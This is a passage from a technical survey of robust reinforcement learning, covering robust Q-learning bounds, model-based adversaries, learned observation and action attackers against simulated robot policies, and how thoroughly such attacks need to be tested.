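r + γ [ (1 − ρ) g(s, a) − (g(s, a) − max_b Q(s′, b))₊ ].

After K rounds, the agent acts greedily on the final Q. With high probability, its worst-case return falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of three terms:

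| Term | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| γᴷ / (1 − γ)² | stopping after K rounds |
| √C (√(6ε_c) + γε_dual) / (1 − γ)² | functions that the two networks cannot represent |
| 16 / (ρ(1 − γ)³) × √(18 C log(2\|F\|\|G\|/δ) / N) | having only N transitions |

The theorem assumes that F, the set of available value functions, and G, the set of available dual functions, are finite. Its bound fails with probability at most 2δ. The completeness error ε_c measures how badly F can fit the robust update of one of its own members. It is zero only if F is closed under the robust Bellman operator, and common function classes are not. The dual error ε_dual measures how far the best g in G is from the minimum of the dual loss.

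The coverage constant C imposes a strong condition on the data. For every policy, including bad ones, no state-action pair may be more than √C times as common under that policy as it is in the dataset. This condition applies only to the nominal model, although the policy is evaluated under the worst-case model. That is reasonable because any probability the adversary shifts goes to the fail-state.

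The bound shows how the error scales, but it is too loose to serve as a certificate. Even with C and the logarithm both equal to 1, at γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5 it takes about two trillion transitions to bring the last term below the largest possible return. The factor 1/ρ in that term is probably an artefact of the proof. Panaganti and colleagues let g range up to 2/(ρ(1 − γ)), but with a fail-state the best g never exceeds the highest next-state value, which is at most 1/(1 − γ).

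RFQI was trained on data from an unmodified simulator and tested in modified versions of it. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, RFQI handled changes in the pushing force and random disturbances to its actions better than two non-robust methods did. It did about as well as a "soft-robust" method that needs training data from several models in the uncertainty set. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, RFQI lost less reward than all three competitors as the leg joint became stiffer.

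### Exploring with a set of plausible value functions

RFL-φ, the online algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, starts without a dataset. The φ stands for the distance measure, which can be TV, χ² or KL. For a general measure, the dual function has two outputs, one for each dual variable, but the principle is the same as in RFQI.

The agent keeps a confidence set of value functions that are consistent with its experience so far. A candidate f consists of one function f_h for each step h of the episode. To test it, the algorithm fits a dual function to f_{h+1}, computes robust targets from all past transitions at step h, and measures the squared error of f_h against these targets. The candidate stays in the set if, at every step,

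squared error of f_h − smallest squared error of any available function ≤ β.

The subtraction is necessary because the targets depend on random next states, so even the correct function can't fit them exactly. The tolerance β is large enough to keep the correct function in the set with high probability.

Before each episode, the agent picks the candidate value function that predicts the highest value for the starting state and follows its greedy policy. The policy is good if the prediction is right. If the prediction is too high, the candidate must violate the robust Bellman equation in some states, and episodes that visit those states add evidence against it until the agent discards it. Tabular methods such as OPROVI-TV explore by adding a bonus to rarely tried actions, whereas RFL-φ explores by choosing among whole value functions.

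How long this takes depends on how many policies the agent must try before ruling out every bad candidate. The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, d, measures this. It is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which, for each policy, some candidate's robust Bellman error averages close to zero over the states and actions that every earlier policy visits in the nominal environment, but not over those that this policy visits.

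In some problems, the average error is the inner product of two vectors of length m, one determined by the candidate and the other by the policy. Once a candidate has passed the test on policies that cover all m directions, it can't fail badly on any other policy, so d is about m, up to a logarithmic factor. For a table, d is at most on the order of the number of state-action pairs. Ghosh and colleagues work out the bound for tables and linear models, but not for the neural networks in their experiments.

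### What the regret bound says

Over K episodes of H steps, the stated bound on robust regret is, up to logarithms,

√(d H² B² K) + ε_dual.

The factor H² comes from adding errors over the steps of an episode. B is the largest value the dual loss can take. It is of order H·min{H, 1/ρ} for TV, H(1 + √ρ) for χ² and Hρ for KL. The main term grows as √K, as it does for OPROVI-TV. The number of states does not appear in the bound, although the omitted logarithm includes the sizes of the two function classes. The theorem assumes exact completeness, a dual class that is accurate for every policy the agent might follow, and an adversary that cannot use transitions of zero nominal probability. TV sets meet the last condition only with fail-states.

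The bound is weaker for small problems because it is general. For a table with S states and A actions, the number of samples grows as S²A², compared with SA for OPROVI-TV. On a grid with 100 cells and four moves, the difference is a factor of 400. The bound is also loose over long horizons. With H = 500 and a TV radius of 0.5, it isn't useful until the agent has played about d million episodes.

Parts of the theorem appear to be wrong as printed. It adds the dual error once for the whole run, but the lemma behind it allows that error at every step of every episode, for a total of KHε_dual. If the error does accumulate this way, the average regret levels off at Hε_dual instead of going to zero. The KL bound also goes to zero as the radius ρ does, even though a radius of zero leaves an ordinary learning problem that still requires data.

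A more serious problem affects χ² sets, for which the chain described earlier is again a counterexample. In the tabular case it satisfies the theorem's assumptions, yet no agent can learn it in polynomially many episodes. The error seems to enter when the proof bounds the regret by Bellman errors averaged over the states the agent visits in the nominal environment, because the worst-case return depends on errors in the states the adversary leads the agent to. This step is much safer for TV sets with a fail-state, since the adversary makes no state other than the fail-state more likely.

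### The step that nobody can compute

Even where the theorem holds, nobody has a practical way to run RFL-φ with a real network. The agent has to find the most optimistic function in the confidence set, and testing a single candidate requires fitting a dual function and a best competing value function at every step. With neural networks, each fit is a non-convex problem, and the search has to repeat these fits for every candidate it tests.

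The agent that Ghosh and colleagues tested on CartPole therefore has no confidence set. It uses two Q-networks and a dual network, and explores by taking random actions with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first 200 episodes. When a random action replaced the agent's choice 30 per cent of the time, the agent earned nearly twice the return of DQN, a standard non-robust method. Its return stayed near the maximum of 500 with poles from a quarter to twice the normal length, while that of the best non-robust method ranged from about 330 to 480. Widening the dual network's layers from 64 to 256 units raised returns by 40 to 250 per cent, depending on the disturbance.

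These gains are weak evidence for the robust update, because the printed pseudocode uses a different one. It trains g to bring (g − v)₊ − (1 − ρ)g close to zero, rather than to minimise its average, and then adds the result to the next-state value in the ordinary target. Setting g = 0 makes the expression exactly zero and reduces the update to ordinary Q-learning. A tolerance parameter, set to 0 or 0.5 depending on the disturbance, allows a small correction. If the code matches the pseudocode, the theorem does not apply to the agent that produced these results.

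The agent also earned up to five times as much reward as OPROVI-TV, which Ghosh and colleagues treat as an exact robust planner. CartPole has four continuous state variables, so a tabular method must divide them into cells. The difference may be due more to the coarseness of those cells than to robust learning.

### Several agents

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) extends learned dual functions to games in which each agent has its own reward and uncertainty set. The goal is an equilibrium, where no agent can raise its worst-case return by changing only its own policy. The paper's algorithm, RoMEX-φ, fits a dual function and a value function for each agent under every combination of deterministic policies. It gives each combination a payoff equal to the estimated robust value minus a penalty for violating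 the robust Bellman equation, and finds an equilibrium of the game with these payoffs.

The regret bound again grows as √K. Ghosh and colleagues stress that it does not depend explicitly on the number of states or joint actions. However, it includes the logarithm of the number of available deterministic policies, which is proportional to the number of states if the agents may use all such policies. The algorithm must also evaluate every combination of these policies in every episode, which is impossible in all but the smallest games.

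The experiment uses a small game with four agents and two steps. Each agent makes one choice, safe or risky. Risky choices can bring higher rewards but also raise the chance of a trap, which is 0.6 if all four agents take the risk. At test time, a shift of 0.4 raises that chance to 1. To enlarge the state space, each agent also sees a random context that has no effect on the game.

With no shift, RoMEX-φ earned 0.338, less than the 0.392 of the same learner trained with a radius of zero. At a shift of 0.4, it still earned 0.277 while the non-robust learner fell to 0.063. The two were equal at a shift of about 0.1, so in this game robust training pays off only if the designer expects a larger change than that. A separate test compared different training radii:

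| Training radius | Return without a shift | Return at a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 |

Most of the benefit comes from the smallest positive radius. The differences among radii of 0.2 and above are far smaller than the variation between the three training runs.

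MORNAVI, a tabular robust method trained with the same radius of 0.3, started at 0.367 and fell to 0.156 over the range of shifts, a much steeper decline than RoMEX-φ's. The irrelevant contexts may explain part of this, because a tabular method has to learn about each one separately while a network can learn to ignore them. Ghosh and colleagues also gave MORNAVI a looser exploration bonus than its theory prescribes.

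The dual network's error fell from 0.224 to 0.099 as its two hidden layers grew from 8 to 256 units each. This supports the assumption that a moderately large network can represent the dual function, at least in a game this simple. The experiment does not test the equilibrium computation, because each agent learned independently. The dual network's task was also easier than in the theory, because it predicted the highest and lowest next-state values, and a simple formula gives the TV worst case from those.

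### Continuous states with a finite list of models

*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids dual functions by changing the uncertainty set. The designer supplies K transition models, such as simulators with different settings, and in each state the adversary chooses a weighted mixture of them. For a fixed policy, the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP with K actions per state, one for each model, however many states there are.

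This structure avoids two problems with approximate robust values. Minimising a value function's robust Bellman error directly is a non-convex problem, and repeated projected updates can diverge unless the adversary is very weak. Li and colleagues instead treat the problem as a game between the policy and the adversary, and evaluate a policy by gradually improving the adversary's choices against it. With linear features, the estimate converges to the robust value up to the features' approximation error. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to find a policy within ε of the best, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Unlike earlier guarantees for continuous states, theirs does not require a small discount factor or a small uncertainty set.

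The agent must be able to sample from each of the K models, so the method suits a designer with adjustable simulators rather than an agent that learns from a single real environment. The list of models may also leave gaps. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse faces uncertain demand, and the designer lists a few plausible customer arrival rates. If arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, a mixture of the rates 5 and 15 can have the same average as a rate of 10, but its variance is 35 instead of 10. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the rate of 10.

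### Planning inside a learned model

A model-based agent learns to predict the next state and reward, then uses simulated experience to plan or to train its policy. An adversary can make this simulation pessimistic by changing the learned model directly, so the method doesn't need a dual function.

A learned model also creates a problem called model exploitation. The planner looks for the actions with the highest predicted return, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have a true return of 10, and its predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest prediction will have a predicted return of about 13.2, but its true return is still 10. In practice, errors are larger where data are scarce, so the planner tends to choose unfamiliar behaviour that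 may be much worse than the alternatives.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, made an adversary the remedy. Their agent has a fixed dataset and seeks the policy with the best return under the worst model that still fits the data. The set of allowed models is

{ T : average over the data of TV(T̂, T)² ≤ ξ },

where T̂ is the model that fits the data best and ξ sets the tolerance. Since the average runs only over pairs in the data, the adversary can predict almost anything elsewhere, and the policy learns to avoid those regions. With high probability the set contains the true model, so the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true return.

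The practical algorithm, RAMBO, alternates between improving the policy and making the model more hostile. It trains the model to minimise

λV − average log-likelihood of the data,

where V is the policy's value in the model and λ controls the strength of the adversary. The gradient of V with respect to the model's parameters is

E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) ∇ log T(s′, r | s, a) ].

The bracketed term is positive when an outcome is better than expected, so a step that lowers V makes good outcomes less likely and bad ones more likely. The likelihood term resists these changes where there are data.

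On twelve datasets from three simulated walking and running robots, RAMBO averaged about 69 per dataset, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Its total was 826.2, compared with 694.4 without the adversary and 773.0 for the best competing method. Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each dataset, one of which turned the adversary off, by testing them in the real environment. Choosing from the data alone lowered the total to 785.5. RAMBO did worse than most competitors on datasets that included expert behaviour. On six maze tasks it scored 67.0 out of 600, while the best method without a learned model scored 378.0.

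The lower bound does not carry over to RAMBO, which replaces the TV constraint with a likelihood term and searches for the worst model by gradient steps that may stop well short of it. The uncertainty set covers only estimation error, not an attacker or a later change in the environment, and the tests used the same environment that produced the data.

### Adding robustness after training

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained agent unchanged and add robustness while it operates. The agent, trained by a standard model-based method, MBPO, already has a policy, a value function V and an ensemble of dynamics models. At each step, a planner starts from the policy's suggested actions, simulates variations on them and carries out the first action of the improved plan.

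An adversary makes the simulations pessimistic. After the model predicts a next state, the adversary shifts that state by up to a fixed distance in the direction that lowers V the most, and the simulation continues from there. One to three gradient steps were enough to find the shift. This is an attack on the dynamics rather than on observations, because the simulated robot really is in the shifted state.

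Here the adversary, like the planner, can exploit model errors. It may push the simulation into states that neither the model nor the value function was trained on, and the planner then defends against dangers that do not exist. Herremans and colleagues stop a simulation when any two models in the ensemble disagree by more than a threshold. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the method did worse than the original agent without this cut-off and better with it.

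The experiments varied damping and gear ratios in Reacher, and torso mass and friction in Hopper, using five trained agents for each. Robust planning slowed the loss of performance in every test, including those that changed two properties at once. On Hopper, planning without the adversary often did not improve performance, so the gain came from the pessimism. On Reacher, planning without the adversary also helped considerably.

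The settings need careful tuning. On Hopper, longer simulations increased robustness, but beyond 70 steps the accumulated model error became overwhelming. The main tests used 40 steps. Performance was stable for shifts between 0.045 and 0.075 and fell at 0.12. Herremans and colleagues adjusted the shift and the cut-off by hand until robustness stopped improving. A designer who cannot test under the changed conditions might not find equally good values.

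Planning can also be too slow for real-time control. With 20-step simulations, each decision on Hopper took 0.09 seconds on a fast graphics card, about eleven times the simulator's 0.008-second interval between actions. Decisions on Reacher took 0.015 seconds each, within its 0.02-second interval.

The method has no guarantee. With a one-step simulation, the calculation is a single robust Bellman update. This isn't true of longer simulations, because the adversary minimises the value learned in the nominal environment instead of the robust value. The two can differ greatly. For example, a path along a cliff edge has a high nominal value if the robot never slips in training, so the adversary may not push the robot towards it, even though a second push would send the robot over. For a walking robot, the worst outcome is often the same under both values, since falling ends the episode in both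 cases.

The cut-off can also fail when models trained on similar data agree but are all wrong, because the simulation then continues into a region that none of them predicts well. Rigter and colleagues designed RAMBO to work without uncertainty estimates because such estimates can be unreliable for neural networks.

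## Finding strong attacks by learning, and training policies against them

The methods in the previous section build the adversary into a value update or a learned model. Another approach is to train the attacker as a second agent with ordinary reinforcement learning, then train the policy to withstand it. This requires only a limit on what the attacker may change at each step. It also works for observation attacks, which robust Bellman updates do not handle well.

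### Attacks on linear models

When the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, so any method for learning in large MDPs can also learn attacks. McMahan and colleagues apply this to linear models. Suppose that transitions are linear in known features, as in the linear MDPs described earlier, and that the victim's action probabilities are linear in features of what it observes. An older formulation of observation attacks treats the whole time step as a single move. If the attacker displays ŝ when the true state is s, the next state is s′ with probability

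Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a).

This expression multiplies the victim's policy by the environment's transitions, so it is quadratic in their parameters. In the meta-MDP, the victim's choice and the environment's response happen at separate subtimes, so each transition involves only one of them. McMahan and colleagues prove that the meta-MDP is then linear too. Its dimension is at most one more than the larger of the victim's and the environment's dimensions, and the extra dimension holds the attacker's reward.

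The printed proof has a gap. After the victim picks an action, the meta-state must still record the true state s, because the environment's response depends on s. A transition to a meta-state that records a different state should therefore have probability zero, but the vectors in the proof give it a positive probability. Copying s without error requires a separate dimension for every state, just as a grid robot whose moves never fail needs a separate factor for every cell.

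The practical conclusion still holds for an attacker who knows the victim's policy. In a linear MDP, the expected value of what follows action a in state s is φ(s, a)·w, with the same weights w for all states and actions. The attacker can average φ(s, a) over the actions the victim would take given a false observation, and use that average as its own feature vector. It then has no more weights to learn than an ordinary agent in the same environment. The quadratic expression is therefore an obstacle only if the attacker must also learn the victim's policy.

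McMahan and colleagues do not prove a matching result for the defender. An efficient general method for defending against observation attacks is very unlikely to exist, because the defence problem is already NP-hard for tables, and a table is a special case of a linear model.

### A learned attacker for a neural network

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, supplied much of the theory for deep networks. Their state-adversarial MDP describes observation attacks by adding to an ordinary MDP a set F(s) of observations that the attacker may display in state s. For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst attack satisfies

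V(s) = min over ŝ in F(s) of { Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] }.

Like the robust Bellman operator, the right-hand side converges to the exact worst case in a small table when used as an update.

Choosing the policy is harder. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 in state A and 0 in state B, action 2 does the reverse, and the attacker can display either state at any time. The policy that would be best without an attacker gets no reward, because the attacker always displays the wrong state. Always choosing action 1 gets 1 in A and 0 in B, always choosing action 2 gets the reverse, and tossing a coin averages 1/2 in each. No memoryless policy is best in both states. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to prove that an optimal memoryless policy may not exist, and that a random policy can beat every deterministic one in some state. A designer therefore has to decide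 how much each starting state matters.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned the attacker's MDP into a practical attack. The attacker is a neural network that takes the true state as input and outputs a change to each number in the observation, clipped to the permitted range. Its reward is the negative of the victim's, and it learns using PPO, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps from the policy's own recent experience. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients, but training requires running the victim many times.

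The tests used simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had a return of 7,117 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 489, and the learned attacker reduced it to −660 by making the robot run backwards. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the corresponding returns were 5,687, 268 and −872. In both tests, the attacker could shift each number in the observation by at most 0.15.

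Weaker attacks can make a policy look much more robust than it is. One Ant policy, trained to respond smoothly to small changes in its input, earned 4,292 without an attack and between 4,662 and 4,986 under three simple attacks, but only 2,511 against the learned attacker.

A learned attack that succeeds proves that a policy is vulnerable, because anyone can rerun the attack and measure the loss. If it fails, a different attack may still succeed. Training would produce an optimal attack if it solved the attacker's MDP exactly, but a neural network trained for a limited time may fall well short of that.

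Learning is also difficult when observations are large. An attacker on Ant has to choose 111 numbers at every step, and an attacker on an 84 by 84 image has to choose 7,056. In 2022 Sun and colleagues proposed dividing the work between a "director" and an "actor". Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, describe how this works. The director learns by reinforcement learning which action â it wants the victim to take. The actor then looks for a permitted observation that makes the victim take it, by minimising

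‖π(ŝ) − â‖² over ŝ in F(s).

On Ant, the director outputs only eight numbers. The actor requires no training, but it needs the victim's gradients, so this attack requires more access to the victim than the one it replaces.

### Training the victim and the attacker in turn

A learned attacker can also serve as a training partner. Zhang and colleagues call their version ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. It works as follows:

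1. Start with untrained networks for the victim and the attacker.
2. Freeze the attacker, let the victim act on the falsified observations, and update the victim to raise its return.
3. Freeze the victim, collect new episodes, and update the attacker to lower that return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training budget runs out, then keep the victim and discard the attacker.

As in the hardness proof for observation attacks, the victim in step 2 faces a partially observable MDP, where memory can help. In a small grid world, an attacker that could report a cell next to the true one made an otherwise optimal policy walk into a trap repeatedly. A planner for partially observable problems found a controller with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward against that attacker. Such planners work only on relatively simple problems, so for the robots Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM,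 a neural network that carries information forward from earlier steps.

The table shows returns without an attack and under the most damaging of six kinds of attack. During training, the regulariser penalises policies whose actions change sharply when the observation changes slightly.

| Training method | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst attack | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
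| PPO | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| PPO with regulariser | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 5,417 | 2,170 | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 5,766 | 2,485 | 5,612 | 716 |
| ATLA with LSTM and regulariser | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Memory alone gave no protection on HalfCheetah and Ant, where PPO with an LSTM fell to −886 and −513. On these two robots, ATLA without the regulariser did much better than PPO but worse than the regulariser alone, especially on Ant, where the observation is large. On Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walker, ATLA with an LSTM did slightly better than the regulariser. Combining ATLA with the regulariser gave the most robust policy on all four robots, which suggests that the two methods address different weaknesses. A smooth network can still follow a risky plan, such as walking close to a trap, and overreacting to small changes can make even a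 cautious plan fail.

Training runs vary a good deal, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness.

### Where the loop breaks

Alternating training may cycle instead of converging. In the left-or-right example, suppose the attacker can set p anywhere between 0 and 0.6, and each side plays its best response to the other's last move. If the victim goes right, the attacker sets p = 0.6 and cuts the return to 1.89. The victim switches to going left, which earns 2.84. The attacker then sets p = 0, which cuts the return to 0, so the victim goes right again and the cycle restarts. The two never settle on the coin toss that guarantees the victim 2.37. Smaller updates slow the cycle but do not necessarily stop it.

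It is hard to tell how often this happens with neural networks. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) alternated between training a victim with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, and training an attacker with PPO. On HalfCheetah, the victim's return under the worst attack was 1,823 after 6 million steps, compared with 2,026 after 1 million for SAC with only a regulariser. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that alternating training has trouble reaching an equilibrium because the two sides' learning speeds need careful balancing, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell cycling from other failures.

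The attacker used in training may also be too weak. In the ATLA experiments, it received one update for each update of the victim, so it was always learning to exploit a policy that was about to change. After training, the victim's policy is fixed, and a new attacker has time to learn to exploit it. Andam and colleagues trained ATLA on HalfCheetah for 2 million steps, without an LSTM or a regulariser. The policy scored 5,401 without an attack, but only 343 against a newly trained attacker of the same kind it had faced in training. Learning to handle earlier attackers had given the victim little protection against later ones.

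An attacker that is too strong causes the opposite problem, because a victim that earns no reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, address this in Overcooked, a game in which two characters cook and serve soup. Their attacker rearranges the kitchen before play starts, for example by leaving an onion on a counter. The defence first uses supervised learning to make the agent behave in the altered kitchen roughly as it did in the original, then continues reinforcement learning on a mixture of normal and altered kitchens. Wang and Liu report much greater robustness than with existing methods. The first stage works because a stray onion seldom makes the original plan impossible. It would be less useful against an attack that requires a completely different plan.

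Finally, alternating training takes longer because the attacker needs its own experience. Nakanishi and colleagues trained PPO for 5 million steps on HalfCheetah and 10 million on Ant, and ATLA for twice as many on each. Andam and colleagues compared training times on HalfCheetah for the same number of steps. ATLA took 2.1 times as long as PPO, and the version with a director and an actor took 3.9 times as long.

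### Getting the attacker from the victim's own value function

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the second learner by using a symmetry. The attacker's return is minus the victim's, so a value function for one is also a value function for the other with the sign reversed. Suppose the victim has learned Q(s, a), the value of executing a in the true state s when attacks continue afterwards. The value of displaying ŝ is then

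V(s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a),

and the attacker wants the ŝ that makes this lowest. Finding it takes a search over observations but no further interaction with the environment.

Their method, VALT, uses an attacker that doesn't always choose the worst observation. In one version, VALT-SOFT, the attacker shows each permitted observation ŝ with probability proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α). If only two observations are permitted, with values of 10 and 8, it picks the worse one 88 per cent of the time when α = 1 and 55 per cent of the time when α = 10. VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate these probabilities. The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes random observations with the worst one that a gradient search can find. In the full method, V(s, ŝ) also includes an entropy term, which SAC uses to encourage varied actions.

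Both versions use SAC and can learn from stored transitions, so they need far fewer steps than ATLA. The scores below are returns under the worst attack tested.

| Robot | ATLA steps | VALT steps | ATLA | SAC with regulariser | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 1 million | 3,504 | 2,026 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 10 million | 0.5 million | 1,806 | 2,947 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
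| Walker2d | 10 million | 1.5 million | 2,359 | 5,180 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 20 million | 3 million | 2,408 | 68 | 1,487 | 2,757 |

SAC accounts for part of VALT's robustness. On Hopper, SAC with no defence scored 2,979 under its worst attack, almost as much as VALT-SOFT. On Walker2d the regulariser alone did better than either version of VALT, and on Ant the best score, 3,196, came from PPO with a regulariser. VALT's clearest advantage was on HalfCheetah, but without an attack the two VALT policies scored only about 6,000 there, while SAC scored 10,985.

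Using old data is also difficult because the stored transitions come from earlier policies that faced different attacks. On Ant, when every observation VALT-SOFT acted on was falsified, it became so pessimistic that training failed. An equal mix of true and falsified observations generally worked well.

### Robustness to changed actions

Action attacks are easier to defend against because the victim still sees the true state. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train a second value function, Q_adv, on the target

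r + γ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of { E[Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)] },

where the victim's policy chooses a′ and the attacker adds δ to it. A few gradient steps find an approximately worst δ. The policy then maximises a weighted average of its ordinary value and Q_adv. Raising one sometimes lowers the other, and in that case the algorithm for deterministic policies removes the conflicting part of each gradient before combining them.

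Nie and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the best policy against the worst attack when the calculations are exact. The proof does not cover neural networks or approximate minimisation. When the victim's policy is random, their attacker is weaker than the one in the Stackelberg defence, because it chooses δ before it sees which action the victim has drawn.

They tested the method on top of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and compared it with an older defence that trains the victim alongside an action attacker. Without an attack, TD3 scored 9,745 on HalfCheetah, the older defence 1,461 and the new method 12,088. On Ant, the scores were 5,548, 705 and 6,228. The new method did better than TD3 without an attack on all four robots, which is unusual for a robust policy.

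The gains under attack varied more between tasks. On Ant, the strongest attack reduced TD3's score to 719 and the new method's only to 2,853, but on HalfCheetah the scores were close, at 2,941 for TD3 and 3,228 for the new method. This attack chooses δ by minimising a value function trained in the same way as Q_adv, so the new method had been trained against a very similar attack. An attacker trained independently might find other weaknesses.

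### Estimating the attack from ordinary experience

Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, uses neither a second agent nor a second value function. It takes episodes collected without an attack and estimates what the return would have been with one. For each action the victim took, bounds on the network's output, which the next section explains, show how far an attacker could have raised or lowered its probability. Advis assumes the lowest probability for actions that turned out better than expected and the highest for those that turned out worse. It then multiplies the return of each episode by

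∏ₜ π_wc(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π_wc is the worst-case probability and π is the policy that collected the data. This technique is called importance sampling. Episodes that an attack would make rarer count for less, and those it would make more common count for more. Training adds a term that rewards a high estimate or penalises a gap between the estimate and the ordinary return.

Because the weight is a product, it can become extremely small or large over long episodes. If an attacker lowers the probability of each action taken from 0.5 to 0.4, the weight is about 0.11 after ten steps and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after a hundred. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a few unusual episodes. Andam and colleagues reduce the problem by using short stretches of each episode, normalising the weights and gradually raising the permitted perturbation during training. Some of these changes introduce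 bias.

Advis finds the worst probability for each action separately, so the probabilities need not add up to one. Each may come from a different false observation, so the estimate is not the return under any particular attacker. The estimate is still useful for training, but the final policy has no certificate of robustness.

Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any attack. All methods trained for 2 million steps, using networks of the same size without an LSTM.

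| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulariser | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| ATLA with director and actor | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the highest worst-case return on every robot. With batches of similar size, it also trained faster than the other robust methods, taking about 1.4 times as long as PPO. On Hopper and Walker2d, it earned roughly a quarter less than the regulariser without an attack, so a designer who expects attacks to be rare might prefer the regulariser on those two robots.

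### How many attackers a test needs

ATLA scored low in that comparison partly because the testing was so thorough. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, whereas earlier work typically used between 30 and about 200. The attackers belonged to three families and differed in settings such as learning rate.

Those settings matter because an attacker that works well against one defence often fails against another. Andam and colleagues ran 432 configurations of the director-and-actor attack against six defences and picked out the strongest 5 per cent for each. The six lists had little in common. If a researcher tunes an attacker on an undefended policy and reuses it against a new defence, the defence may therefore seem robust only because the attacker is badly tuned.

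No family of attack was reliably the strongest. On Walker2d, the director-and-actor version of ATLA earned 3,736 under the best director-and-actor attack and 4,701 under the best ATLA-type attack. But an older method, which learns a value function for the victim and follows its gradient, reduced the same policy to 1,624. Nakanishi and colleagues similarly found that on HalfCheetah, a gradient attack on the victim's own value function reduced VALT-EPS to 4,647, while the best of four learned attackers reduced it only to 5,216.

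Averages over many attackers hide the failures that a real attacker would look for. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the best mean and median return collapsed under a few of the 432 attacks, while another agent never did. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum return, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. On Walker2d the ranking depends on the fraction used, with Advis doing better over the worst 2 per cent and the regulariser doing better over larger fractions.

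Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. Evaluating six methods on one robot took about 8,300 hours of processor time. Smaller searches came close but missed the worst case. In a test with the older gradient-based attack, randomly chosen sets of up to 56 configurations never produced a stronger attacker than the full grid. The full grid could also miss the worst case, since even 2,328 failed attacks would not rule out a successful one.

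### Disturbances the training did not include

A policy trained against one kind of attacker may face a different disturbance in use. *RobustRLlib*, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests methods both on the disturbances they were designed for and on others. Robust methods had normalised scores 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the most severe.

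Some methods also protected against disturbances they were not trained on. Among methods that learn through live interaction, ATLA with the regulariser had the best scores for both disturbed observations and disturbed actions, although it trains only against false observations. SAC trained in simulators with randomly varied physical properties had the best scores for changed dynamics, as intended, and also for delays in carrying out actions. Among methods that learn from a fixed dataset, the best method depended on the disturbance, and most scores were close to those of the non-robust algorithm on which the methods build.

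Chen and colleagues tested the strongest live learner, ATLA with the regulariser, under simultaneous changes to physical properties, forces and timing. Its score fell to less than half its undisturbed level, lower than under any of the changes alone. On the locomotion task, delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds, because a robot that corrects its balance too late falls over.

These scores indicate how a policy copes on average across many disturbances, not how it would fare against an attacker searching for the worst one. They also raise doubts about how researchers limit attackers. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy built on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The strongest blur changed the images by 13 per cent but cut performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered them about seven times as much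 and had almost no effect on performance. Most of the attacks in this section limit the size of each pixel change, and by that measure the brightness change would be the more dangerous of the two.

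## Bounding what a perturbation can do to a network at each step

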